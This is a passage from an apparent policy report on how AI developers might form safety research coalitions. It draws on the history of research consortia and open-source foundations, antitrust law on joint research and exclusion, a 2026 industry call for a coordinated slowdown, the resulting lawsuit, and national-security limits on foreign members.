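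Sharing only among members limits these dangers and gives developers a reason to join, but it leaves outsiders less safe and prevents independent researchers from checking the work. Delaying publication is a compromise for results that will eventually be safe to publish. Suppose exclusive access to a year's results is worth 12 to a member, and the results stay useful for a year. Publishing them after six months preserves about half that value, or 6, just above the 5.8 needed to keep all eight developers in the coalition.

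The members must also be willing to withhold the method for those six months from a developer that leaves. For the method that halves a 1 percent risk, the delay would add only 1.25 to each remaining member's expected loss, so they could probably accept it. If the method would prevent a likely disaster, they would have good reason to share it immediately.

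## Why open-source foundations last when other research ventures break up

Anyone may copy open-source software, so a company can use it without paying dues to the group that develops it. As with published safety research, this should make it hard for such groups to keep their members, and they do lose many. Yet competing companies have developed the Linux operating system together for decades, while other research ventures have shrunk or dissolved. The software survives these departures because a company that leaves cannot take the shared code away from the others.

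### How research ventures end

Kogut (1989), in *The Stability of Joint Ventures*, combined questionnaires with industry data to estimate a hazard model, which gives a venture's chance of ending at each age if it has survived until then. Reciprocal dealings and long-term relationships between partners made ventures more stable, probably because a firm that broke one agreement could suffer in the others. Rivalry between partners made ventures less stable, as did changes in the largest firms' share of the industry.

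Kogut (1988), in *Joint ventures*, proposes that firms also use ventures to learn from one another. A partner that has learned what it wanted has less reason to stay, so a venture can end without having failed.

SEMATECH, the American chipmakers' consortium, had 14 members in 1988. According to *SEMATECH Revisited*, three withdrew in 1992 "for a variety of reasons". That left 11, an average loss of about 6 percent a year since 1988. When GAO (1992), the auditor of the US Congress, surveyed the members, only Micron Technology did not reply, and it had already announced plans to leave.

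In 1991, SEMATECH was spending more than 60 percent of its $200 million budget on development by equipment makers instead of on its own production line (Los Angeles Times, 1991). A chipmaker that had joined to learn manufacturing methods then got less of what it was paying for, and competitors outside the consortium could eventually buy the improved machines too. This shift may have contributed to the exits, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

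The reasons for later discontent are clearer. Motorola reportedly said that priorities had changed after new members joined. Tech Monitor adds that members spent far more on their own research than on SEMATECH's and did not want to share manufacturing methods with competitors. National Semiconductor had already left, and SEMATECH had to persuade Conexant and Lucent to stay. A notice in the Federal Register (2015), the US government's official journal, lists ten more withdrawals, including those of Qualcomm Technologies and Renesas.

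Departures from such a venture hurt the remaining members. SEMATECH's members supplied at least half of its budget and lent it about 60 percent of its technical staff, usually for two years, according to GAO's *Federal Research* (1992). A company that left could take back its money and its engineers. Ventures partly protect themselves by making it expensive to leave. Chief Executive's *Why Joint Ventures Die So Quickly* compares each partner's investment to a hostage, because a partner that breaks the contract can lose it.

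### What a foundation owns and what its members buy

An open-source foundation is a non-profit organization that looks after software developed jointly by several companies. The foundation holds the project's name and accounts, rather than one of the competitors. *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes how the PyTorch Foundation manages the website, code repository and social media accounts of PyTorch, a popular program for building AI models. Anyone may copy the code, but the trademark owner decides who may use the name.

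The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect AI models to tools and data, now belongs to a Linux Foundation company and takes contributions under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to mcp.directory's *MCP Foundation 2026*. Because that licence gives permanent permission to copy the code, a company that quits the foundation can keep using every version it already has, and so can a rival that never joined.

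Open-source foundations give paying members influence. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP and other software for AI agents, sells membership at several levels. The fees below, from its *Members* page, are for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation.

| Level | Fee | Main benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum (limited to eight, now full) | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat on the governing board |
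| Gold | $200,000 | The right to nominate someone for a shared board seat |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on staff numbers | A place in working groups |
| Associate (approved non-profits, universities and public bodies) | Free | Participation without a vote |

Developers usually earn control over the code by doing good work on it. When the Model Context Protocol (MCP) moved to the foundation, the project announced that its maintainers, who approve changes, would stay in charge of technical decisions (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The foundation's board controls the budget, recruits members and approves new projects.

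A company that buys Platinum membership in the AAIF gets a say in which projects the foundation takes on, but not the right to rewrite them. Nalley (2026) reports in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* that a committee with one representative from each Platinum member sets the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals.

### How this changes the decision to join or leave

Unlike a company that leaves a closed venture, one that leaves an open-source foundation can still use the shared results, as it could after leaving a coalition that publishes its research. A member therefore stays only if the influence is worth more than the dues.

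A foundation therefore has little power to stop members from leaving and has to keep its dues low. SEMATECH charged even its smallest members $1 million, nearly three times the Agentic AI Foundation's highest fee.

Companies pay dues, and their engineers also write most of the code. A company that improves the software for its own use can keep the changes private, but it then has to fit them into each new version. Suppose this costs 3 a year, while getting the project to accept the changes costs 8 once. Contributing them pays off within three years, unless it helps competitors so much that the company loses more in sales than it saves in maintenance.

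Neutral ownership also makes it safer to build on the code. Yue and Nagle (2025), in *Igniting Innovation*, distinguish access rights, which let a company use a technology, from control rights, which let it decide how the technology develops. A company with access but no control may hesitate to invest, because whoever has control could later make its investment worthless, a problem economists call *hold-up*. Suppose a chipmaker must spend 10 to make a program run well on its chips, and earns 15 if the program keeps supporting them but nothing if it stops. The chipmaker invests only if it thinks the chance of continued support is above two thirds. A board of several companies might be able to offer that assurance when a competitor with sole control may not.

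If the owner does turn against the other users, they can *fork* the project, which means copying the code and developing it separately under another name. A fork is difficult because the users have to replace the owner's engineers and persuade others to switch, but the possibility of one limits what the owner can demand. No member can lock the others out of the existing code, although sanctions law can force a project to turn away particular contributors.

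### Why rivals share protocols and keep their products private

Companies mostly pool work on software that none of them sells but that makes their own products more useful. *Lessons Learned from Applying Social Network Analysis* (2015) describes this in OpenStack, free software for running a cloud computing service. Rackspace and NASA started it, and companies competing for the same revenue then developed it jointly. Hewlett-Packard and IBM, for example, both sold computing services based on OpenStack and worked on Nova, its computing component.

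MCP plays a similar role for AI products. If eight AI products each had their own way of connecting to tools, the makers of 100 tools would need 800 connectors to reach them all. With a common protocol, each product and each tool needs only one connector, for a total of 108. This makes every developer's models more useful, and customers still choose between them.

That alone doesn't explain why a developer would let rivals use its protocol. Bloch's model covers common standards as well as shared know-how, and in the example with A = 50, six of the eight firms would keep the standard to themselves. But an AI developer left out of a protocol can write another one and look for allies. If the industry split into two groups of four, each firm would earn 36.0, less than the 41.5 it would earn if all eight used one standard. If it split into groups of five and three, each firm in the larger group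 would earn 45.9. A common standard therefore appeals most to companies that aren't sure they would end up in the larger group.

*The Private Value of Open Source Innovation* lists other ways the sponsor of an open project can gain: outsiders improve the technology, the sponsor has more control over how it develops, and customers find it harder to switch because they have built around it. Giving code away can therefore strengthen a leader's position. The Linux Foundation told The Stack that the companies behind the Agentic AI Foundation "want to make a market here".

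### Companies leave and the code remains

The best figures on departures come from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Will Stop Contributing to OSS Projects?*, studied 1,322 companies that worked on it for at least three months between 2005 and 2023. On average, about 12 percent stopped contributing each year, twice the rate at which SEMATECH lost members between 1988 and 1992. At a constant 12 percent, half of any group of companies would have stopped contributing after about five and a half years.

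The comparison is somewhat unfair to the kernel, because SEMATECH's members had all made large commitments, while a kernel contributor may be a small company that fixed a few problems and had nothing more to add. Companies that left the kernel had typically contributed less from the start and collaborated less with others. But one in six of them had once ranked in the top 20 percent by number of commits (submitted sets of code changes). The kernel could withstand these departures because other companies kept working on it. In 2023 companies still made about 70 percent of its commits.

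OpenStack has had more trouble replacing the companies it lost. Zhang, He and Zhou (2022), in *Commercial Participation in OpenStack*, found that the number of contributing companies fell 61 percent, from 222 in the 14th version to 86 in the 24th. More than half of the companies that joined in a given version later withdrew. A developer at one of them, Aeode, explained that its attempt to build a public cloud had failed.

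Another reason for leaving was disagreement over direction. *Turnover of Companies in OpenStack* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) surveyed core developers at companies that had withdrawn and identified eight reasons, according to Qin and colleagues. Companies left when their plans diverged from the project's, much as Motorola disliked the new priorities at SEMATECH. Open code does not prevent such disagreements, but it means they do less harm to everyone else.

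A company that leaves can also come back. Citrix, which sold cloud software, turned away from OpenStack in 2011. It bought a competing system, CloudStack, and gave its code to another foundation. *Cooperation among competitors in the open-source arena* (2016) reports that Citrix returned as a sponsor of the OpenStack Foundation in 2015, and that ten developers had contributed to both systems.

Available code is of little use if nobody maintains it. Rackspace launched Quark, an OpenStack project for connecting large networks, and work on it stopped after Rackspace withdrew. According to *Commercial Participation in OpenStack*, about 70 percent of the projects in each version may depend mainly on one company. Projects with a more dominant company attracted fewer other companies and volunteers. Of 34 developers who answered a survey, 18 thought domination kept other companies away, and some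 said smaller contributors feared becoming free labor for the main sponsor.

A sponsor's departure can also discourage people who never worked with it. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, developed the programming language Rust and laid off many of its Rust developers in August 2020. *Anchor Sponsor Firms in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (Németh and Wachs, 2025) tracked nearly 30,000 developers working with the language. Weekly commits fell by 9 percent immediately after the layoffs, although developers with Mozilla email addresses had made only 1.1 percent of commits in the first half of that year. Former Mozilla employees and their close collaborators soon resumed work. Developers with weaker ties to Mozilla were still less active six months later, and fewer newcomers arrived.

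Németh and Wachs conclude that Mozilla's support had reassured developers that Rust would last. A foundation with several large backers can reassure them more durably, since it would survive any single company's budget cut. The Rust Foundation now manages the language, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon are among the main contributors.

### PyTorch after Meta gave up control

In September 2022 Meta handed PyTorch to a new foundation whose board included Nvidia, AMD, Google and Microsoft. Anyone could already use and modify the code, so the transfer changed control but not access. Yue and Nagle used the transfer to study how control affects participation. They followed 4,138 contributors from April 2020 to September 2023, including 964 who worked for 72 large or well-known outside companies.

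Participation by outside companies rose by about 25 percent and stayed higher. The whole increase came from chipmakers, which need PyTorch to keep supporting their hardware. Cloud providers and companies that build applications with PyTorch did not change their participation. They had less to fear from Meta's control because they could keep using PyTorch even if they disagreed with Meta. This pattern supports the hold-up explanation, because a general improvement in PyTorch's reputation would probably have attracted the other companies too. The result also held when Yue and Nagle compared PyTorch with TensorFlow, Google's competing program.

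Meta's participation rose at first and then fell. A company with less control over a project's future has less reason to invest in it, so sharing control can reduce the total work if the sponsor was doing most of it. The total number of contributors rose slightly here, but the 72 outside companies had made only about 7 percent of the commits, so a 25 percent rise in their participation was small compared with Meta's contribution.

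The timing is also less clear than the public announcement suggests, because Meta had discussed the transfer privately with the Linux Foundation for over two years, and a few companies knew of it by spring 2022. Nagle's laboratory receives money from the Linux Foundation, which had no role in the analysis.

### The Agentic AI Foundation

Direct competitors in AI also founded a body of this kind. The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) began on 9 December 2025 with three projects: Anthropic's MCP; goose, a program from the payments company Block for building agents; and AGENTS.md, OpenAI's standard format for giving instructions to coding agents. Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg and Cloudflare joined the three founders as Platinum members.

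Membership grew from 49 at the launch to 146 in February 2026 and 247 in August. On 22 October the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reported 305 members. Large Chinese technology companies also joined at the Gold level. Huawei and Lenovo had joined by February, Alibaba joined in August, and Ant Group had joined by October. The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* announced Alibaba's membership. The foundation includes American developers of closed models as well as Alibaba, which releases open-weight ones.

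Membership is broadly open at the lower levels but closed at the top. American companies hold all eight Platinum places, so a Chinese developer that joins now can compete for the shared Gold seat but cannot buy a guaranteed one. This resembles the exclusion in Bloch's and Yi's models, except that the excluded company loses influence rather than access to the technology.

Competitors have worked together at the Agentic AI Foundation. In January 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic released MCP Apps, a jointly developed extension that lets tools show forms and charts inside a chat. Nalley, who chairs the governing board, credits the foundation's neutral governance. But OpenAI had adopted MCP while Anthropic still controlled it, so adoption did not require neutrality. Neutrality may still have made OpenAI more willing to help develop the protocol. EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four Projects to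 Reach 10 Hosted Initiatives* (2026) reports that the foundation hosted ten projects by October.

The membership figures show that many companies want to join, but not that they will stay. OpenStack also attracted hundreds of companies before most of them left. Better evidence of stability would be how many companies renew their membership and how many still send engineers after the first few years.

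### Limits of the foundation model

A few companies may do most of the work even when a project has many members. *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects* (2024) found that Meta made 84 percent of companies' commits to PyTorch, while Nvidia made 3 percent and Google 1 percent. Google made 85 percent of companies' commits to TensorFlow. But its share of TensorFlow measured by lines of code was 34 percent, with Nvidia at 15 percent and Intel at 12, so counting only commits can exaggerate one company's dominance.

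A company can also keep control in practice after giving up formal control. As of July 2024, nearly two years after the transfer, only Meta employees could give final approval to changes in PyTorch, because Meta ran its own products directly from the latest version of the code. The other companies had votes on the board but still needed Meta's staff to approve their changes.

An open licence covers the versions already released, but it doesn't oblige a company that owns the code to offer future versions on the same terms. In 2021 Elastic stopped releasing new versions of Elasticsearch under an open-source licence. Amazon continued developing the last open version under the name OpenSearch, which is now a Linux Foundation project. Users kept their access, but the developers split between two programs. A neutral owner is less likely to change the licence in this way because it has no product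 of its own to protect.

A more basic limit for a safety coalition is that companies can share code without accepting any duties. A developer has a commercial reason to follow a protocol, because departing from it immediately cuts off its connections to other companies' tools, but its product works as well as before if it skips a safety test. A foundation could distribute the test software to everyone, including Chinese and open-weight developers, but each would still decide whether to run it and what to do about a bad result.

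The foundation's trademark could put some pressure on developers. Any developer could download the tests, but only those that passed them under independent supervision could display the mark. This would work if customers or insurers demanded the mark.

Supervised testing and new safety research would also cost much more than maintaining a protocol. The eight Platinum fees at the Agentic AI Foundation total $2.8 million, compared with SEMATECH's 1991 budget of $200 million. A coalition that paid for large experiments would need much higher dues, so its members would need a stronger reason to stay than influence over shared code.

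## Antitrust rules on admission and exclusion

Direct competitors sit together on the board of the Agentic AI Foundation, which offers only eight guaranteed seats. Antitrust law is relevant to both facts because it limits what rivals may agree on and sometimes forces them to admit another rival. American and European authorities mostly tolerate joint research, including ventures that choose their own members. They intervene when members agree to restrict what they sell or develop, or when an outsider cannot realistically compete without what the members share.

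### When rivals may do research together

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing between competitors, as illegal *per se*, so the companies cannot defend them by pointing to benefits. Courts judge most other agreements, including those for joint research, under the *rule of reason*. The plaintiff has to show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, for example by making a product cheaper or better. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

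The outcome of such a case is uncertain, and a plaintiff who wins a private antitrust suit normally collects three times its loss. In 1984 Congress passed what is now the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to make joint research less risky, and in 1993 it extended the law to joint production. The act guarantees research joint ventures the rule of reason. If the members notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing, a plaintiff can collect only its actual loss, plus interest and legal costs. For a loss of $100 million, the members would owe about $100 million instead of $300 million.

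The notification names the members and describes the venture's aims, and the government publishes a notice in the Federal Register. Members have to report each change in membership within 90 days to keep the protection, which is why the Federal Register lists companies that left SEMATECH. The agencies can still sue, and so can a rival that the members turned away, because filing does not amount to approval.

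The act does not require a research venture to admit anyone, and it expressly allows members to keep their results to themselves. It sets nationality conditions only for joint production. It does not protect members who exchange price or cost information that the project does not require. Nor does it protect members who restrict one another's separate research beyond what is needed to stop a partner from misusing confidential information. A promise among AI developers to slow down would be such a restriction.

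### When members may turn a rival away

The American cases on refused membership began with United States v. Terminal Railroad Association (1912). In the late nineteenth century, 24 railroad lines met at St. Louis, and a group of railroads bought the bridges, ferry and terminals that trains needed to cross the Mississippi there. Another railroad could use them only if every owner consented. The Supreme Court found that this arrangement broke the Sherman Act, largely because the terrain made a separate crossing impractical. The Court let the association continue because a shared terminal was efficient, but ordered the owners to admit any other railroad as a co-owner on just and reasonable terms, and to serve those that preferred not to become owners.

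The next case involved a service that rivals could duplicate. The Associated Press, a news agency owned by more than 1,200 newspapers, did not let its members sell news to non-members. A newspaper could join easily if it competed with no member. If it competed with a member who objected, it needed a majority vote of all members and had to pay 10 percent of everything the agency had charged members in the same city and field since 1900, which in New York came to more than $1 million. In 1945 the Supreme Court held the rules illegal, even though other news agencies existed. The agency could still choose its members, but it could no longer consider whether an applicant would compete with an existing one.

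Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery (1985) made it harder for excluded firms to win antitrust suits. About 100 office-supply retailers in the Pacific Northwest jointly owned a wholesaler and shared its profits. They expelled Pacific Stationery, which sold both wholesale and retail, without a hearing or an explanation. Pacific could still buy at the members' prices but lost its share of the profits. The Supreme Court refused to treat the expulsion as automatically illegal, holding that courts should do so only if the cooperative has market power or exclusive access to something firms need to compete. Otherwise, the excluded firm has to prove harm under the rule of reason.

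In 1990 Dean Witter, which issued the Discover card, bought a failed savings bank in Utah that was already a Visa member, and planned to issue Visa cards through it. Visa's rules barred any bank that issued Discover or American Express cards, though they allowed MasterCard. Dean Witter sued over the exclusion and won a jury verdict, but a federal appeals court reversed it in 1994. Yi summarizes the decision as finding that Visa lacked the market power to do Dean Witter substantial harm. Dean Witter was, after all, already competing with its own card.

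Dennis Carlton and Steven Salop objected that the court had looked at each Visa bank's power separately when it should have looked at what the banks could do together. In the example with eight firms and A = 50, when six firms exclude the other two, each of the six makes only 14.5 percent of the industry's output, which seems harmless. But together they make 87 percent, and each outsider earns less than a fifth of what a member earns.

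A later case challenged Visa and MasterCard rules that barred each network's member banks from issuing American Express or Discover cards. In 2003 another federal appeals court upheld a ruling that these bans were illegal. A research coalition that forbids its members to sign separate agreements with an excluded rival would risk a similar challenge, especially if the members include most of the industry's leading firms.

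Members can also shut out a rival's product by writing a standard that it cannot meet. In 1980 the association that publishes the main American electrical code was about to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires in buildings. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it, officially because of fire risk. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. In Allied Tube v. Indian Head (1988), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict for a maker of plastic conduit. A safety standard for AI could raise the same dispute. If it required developers to monitor every user, developers of open-weight models could not comply. A court would ask whether the danger justified the rule or whether the closed developers had simply outvoted a competitor.

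### Whether courts should force a coalition open

The economic case for ordering a coalition to admit its rivals is Yi's result that open membership brings every firm in and lowers the price. The counterargument is that founders may not pay for research if they expect courts to make them share the results with firms that join later.

In the eight-firm example, each firm earns 32.1 with no coalition. Suppose that six firms can pool their know-how only after building a common database, which costs each of them 12. If they can keep the other two out, each earns 50.6 from the market and has 38.6 left after paying for the database, so it is worth building. If they have to admit both for free, each earns 41.5 and has 29.5 left, which is less than if they had done nothing, so forced access prevents the investment. If the database cost each founder less than 9.4, the six would build it under either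 rule.

Charging latecomers a fee, which Carlton and Salop favor, can restore the founders' incentive to invest. If the two latecomers each pay 9, an equal share of the total cost, each of the eight firms ends up with 32.5. The founders then do slightly better than with no coalition, and buyers get the lower price.

Setting the fee is harder when the research might fail, because a latecomer can wait until it has worked. Suppose a database with the same cost has an even chance of being useful. A latecomer that pays 9 if the database is useful and nothing otherwise has an expected cost of 4.5, while a founder's is 10.5. To make waiting no cheaper than founding, the fee has to be 18, twice the latecomer's share of what the founders actually spent. To set that fee, a judge would have to work out years later how likely success had seemed at the start.

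An order to admit a rival has little effect unless the court also controls the admission fee. In this example, each latecomer would earn 9.7 outside the coalition and 41.5 inside, so it would pay up to 31.8 to join. Members that wanted to keep it out could ask for more, as the Associated Press did with its charge on competing newspapers.

The Supreme Court has become wary of ordering companies to share with competitors. In Verizon v. Trinko (2004), it said it had never adopted a general doctrine requiring companies to share essential facilities, and warned that such orders could discourage investment and make judges act as central planners. That case concerned one company's refusal to help its competitors, and courts remain more suspicious when several competitors refuse together. Still, the argument for compelled access is much stronger for know-how that already exists, or that taxpayers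 funded, than for research that members have yet to pay for.

### European rules on sharing results

The European Union bans agreements that restrict competition but exempts some whose benefits outweigh the harm. To qualify, an agreement has to improve production or technical progress and give buyers a fair share of the gain. It may contain only the restrictions it needs, and enough competition must remain. Companies normally have to assess for themselves whether their agreement qualifies. For joint research, a block exemption regulation that took effect in July 2023 offers more certainty, because it exempts every agreement that meets its conditions.

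If the partners compete with one another, their combined market share may not exceed 25 percent when they sign. Among eight firms with equal market shares, a coalition of two is within this limit. Three firms would have 37.5 percent, and the coalition of six that forms in Bloch's model would have 75 percent. A coalition above the limit can still be legal, but its members must show that their agreement satisfies the general test. Partners that don't compete face no such limit while the research lasts.

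The regulation also requires that every member have full access to the final results, for further research and for use in its products, as soon as they become available. Members may charge one another for access, but not so much that they effectively prevent it. If members plan to use the results separately, each must also let the others use any of its older know-how that is indispensable for doing so. An AI safety coalition could not rely on the exemption if it gave its largest members the results six months before the rest.

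The regulation gives these rights only to members and gives outsiders no right to join, so an excluded firm would usually have to argue that the coalition is abusing a dominant position. In 1998, the European Court of Justice set a strict test for refusals to share, in a case where the publisher of a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger competitor's home-delivery network. The publisher had to show that the refusal would eliminate its ability to compete and that the network was indispensable. The network probably was not indispensable, because newspapers could also be sold by post and in shops. In a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, the Court did not require indispensability for a platform that its owner had developed for others to use. This ruling could help an outsider if a coalition had built a testing platform for the whole industry, but not if it had built one only for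 its members.

### Coalitions that include too many rivals

A coalition can avoid complaints about exclusion by admitting everyone, but then no competitor remains to do the research differently. This is why the European exemption has a market-share limit. Similarly, under their 2000 guidelines, the American agencies would ordinarily not challenge a research venture if at least three other independent efforts could serve as close substitutes. In an industry of eight firms with separate laboratories, up to five could join, leaving three outside. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, so companies now have less official advice about the limits.

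An all-firm coalition can also make it easier for members to do less research, as Yi expects when they set their budgets jointly. In the 1950s, American carmakers agreed to share research and patents on equipment that reduced air pollution. In 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had used this agreement to delay the equipment. According to the complaint, they had agreed in 1961 not to install one device outside California until the 1963 models, although it could have been ready a year earlier. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing and promised not to restrain one another's decisions about when to install such equipment.

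In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the agreement. The companies had met to discuss technical development, and much of that cooperation was lawful, but they broke the law by agreeing on how well their cars would clean the exhaust.

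### The request to coordinate the pace of AI

AI developers asked for permission to limit technical progress together, although their stated aim was safety. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together and put more effort into safety. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that Amodei wanted the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least to issue a narrow waiver for some of them. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) publicly agreed the same day. Sam Altman of OpenAI added that his company did not need an exemption or new legislation before it started.

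The government reacted coldly. On 15 September, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and argued that the regulations would protect established companies from new competitors. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and Senator Josh Hawley ruled out supporting an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators. It describes a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond a waiver for safety conversations.

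Some critics of the antitrust exemption still want the companies to discuss safety with each other. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse, but propose a way to structure safety talks until the federal government provides more leadership.

Ferguson's objection amounts to a charge of raising rivals' costs. It is strongest against rules that a large developer can afford to follow and a small one cannot, such as a requirement to run months of tests before each release. It is much weaker against shared research that anyone may read, because free safety methods lower a newcomer's cost of meeting the same standard.

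Unlike a closed research pool, an agreement to slow development benefits firms that stay out of it, as a price cartel does. Members hold back their own products, so an outsider can catch up and win customers while sharing in any safety benefits. Members would therefore want every serious competitor to join, but antitrust authorities are most suspicious of agreements that include all of them.

### Buist v. Anthropic

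In Buist v. Anthropic PBC, filed on 18 September in a federal court in northern California, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They seek to represent paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini nationwide. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they accuse the companies of agreeing to improve competing products more slowly. The plaintiffs want triple damages and an order to stop the alleged agreement. According to Huamani, they argue that a slowdown makes a subscription worth less than under normal competition.

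The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' responses as acceptance. It also uses the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent. The plaintiffs have more concrete evidence from OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, who confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The value of that evidence depends heavily on what they were working on, because comparing safety tests would not amount to a slowdown.

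The plaintiffs have to show that the companies made an agreement, not just that they held the same opinion. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required antitrust complaints to contain facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and similar behavior alone is not enough. An executive who writes that the industry should slow down has not necessarily promised that their own company will. Writing "we will delay our next model if you delay yours" would be much stronger evidence. The request for a waiver is weak evidence by itself, since a careful company might ask for one before making any agreement.

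Subscribers also have to prove a loss. They buy directly from the companies, which makes it easier to claim damages under federal law, but they would need to estimate how good the products would have been without the alleged agreement. For example, if 10 million subscribers each paid $240 a year and a slowdown made the service worth 5 percent less, the loss would be $120 million a year, or $360 million after tripling. If the companies never slowed down, there may be no loss to measure.

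The complaint does not allege that the companies invented their safety concerns, but sincerity may not help them much. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that forbade members to compete on price for a client's work. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that a defendant cannot justify an agreement under the rule of reason by arguing that competition itself is harmful. A shared test that makes a model more reliable for customers can count as a benefit to competition, but it is harder to count a lower chance of a disaster that would mostly hurt people other than customers.

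The plaintiffs say they do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for rules or an exemption. Such an objection would be unlikely to succeed, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that competitors may lobby the government together. A law requiring each developer to slow down would remove the need for a private agreement.

### What developers can do without an exemption

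Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. That seems right for joint research but much less so for an agreed slowdown. The deciding factor is whether the agreement limits what a developer may build or sell.

| Agreement between competing developers | Limit on products or separate research | Likely treatment in the United States |
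|---|---|---|
| Develop a test for hidden aims together | None | Rule of reason, with reduced damages if the members notify the agencies |
| Warn one another about new attacks | None | Low risk if they leave out prices and product plans |
| Wait two weeks for a partner to finish testing a model | Short and tied to the test | Rule of reason if the testing needs the delay |
| Release no model that fails a common test | Depends on the test | Uncertain, especially if rivals wrote the test |
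| Train no larger models for a year | Direct | High risk, possibly illegal *per se* |

The Justice Department and the FTC have accepted arrangements like the second one. In 2014 they stated that properly designed sharing of cyberattack information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The third and fourth agreements are harder because they combine useful safety work with a limit on sales. Developers could reduce the risk by having an independent body write and run the common test, while each company decides for itself how to respond to a failure. The 1984 act, as amended in 2004, also limits damages against bodies that write standards through open and balanced procedures, but the companies that take part can still face triple damages.

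Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (17 November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but saw value in official guidance. The Chamber is a business lobby and doesn't report how many experts held each view, so the answers show the range of opinion better than its balance. One expert noted that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that restrict competition. Another, citing the engineers' case, warned against letting agencies accept less competition in exchange for safety, since other social goals could then justify restrictions too. At least one favored an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination.

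Several writers have suggested a *business review letter*, in which the Justice Department states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed agreement. Companies usually wait months for one, but early in the Covid-19 pandemic the antitrust agencies promised to answer urgent requests within seven days. AI developers could submit a specific research plan, including its members, admission rules and limits on shared information, and learn whether the government objects. A favorable letter would not bind a court or stop subscribers from suing. Developers would still learn more from it than from the present debate, because they would have to describe an actual agreement to get one.

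## National-security limits on foreign members

In the models of Bloch and Yi, any firm in the industry can propose a coalition or accept an invitation. In practice, a government can rule out some members before firms choose. It may fund only domestic members, require a licence to share knowledge with foreign ones, or forbid all dealings with a particular company.

### Nationality rules in consortia

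SEMATECH, the American chipmakers' consortium, began partly as a defense project. In 1987 a Pentagon advisory board warned that the decline of American chipmakers might threaten national security. GAO found that by 1989 four of the top five suppliers of chipmaking equipment were Japanese. The Defense Department paid half of the consortium's budget, and the statute, as reproduced by Justia, required SEMATECH to transfer its technology to members quickly so that "United States semiconductor firms" would become more productive. Only US companies could join. When the Japanese chipmaker NEC applied in 1988, SEMATECH rejected it, even though NEC had a factory in the United States.

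SEMATECH stopped excluding foreign firms at about the same time as it lost its federal subsidy. According to *SEMATECH Revisited*, the consortium decided in 1995 to work with foreign companies on larger silicon wafers, and federal funding stopped in fiscal 1996. A few years later it had eight American and five foreign members, which together made a much larger share of the world's chips than the founders had. Public funding was probably a bigger reason for the exclusion than the members' own wishes. But American chipmakers had also recovered by then, so they had less to fear from Japanese partners.

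The *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (U.S. Congress, 1993) has a milder rule that applies only to joint production. Under section 7, a production venture gets the act's limit on damages only if its main facilities are in the United States. Every company that controls a member must also be American or come from a country whose antitrust law treats Americans in such ventures as well as it treats its own firms.

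A single unqualified member therefore removes the protection for all the others. In the earlier example, that protection saved the members about $200 million. If they had a 5 percent chance of losing such a suit, admitting an unqualified member would raise the venture's expected cost by about $10 million. A coalition that only does safety research avoids this problem, but one that also sells a testing service might not.

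Current American programs for AI research fall between these two rules. The Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy program that applies AI to science, offered about $294 million for research teams in 2026. The department's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026) allows a foreign institution to join a team but not to lead it, and advises a team that wants to pay a foreign partner to show that no American partner has the same skills. Individual researchers don't have to be citizens or permanent residents. The program defines a domestic organization by its location and the laws it obeys, and doesn't mention ownership. NEC's American factory might have met that definition. The department lists Nokia and Siemens among the mission's partners, alongside OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia.

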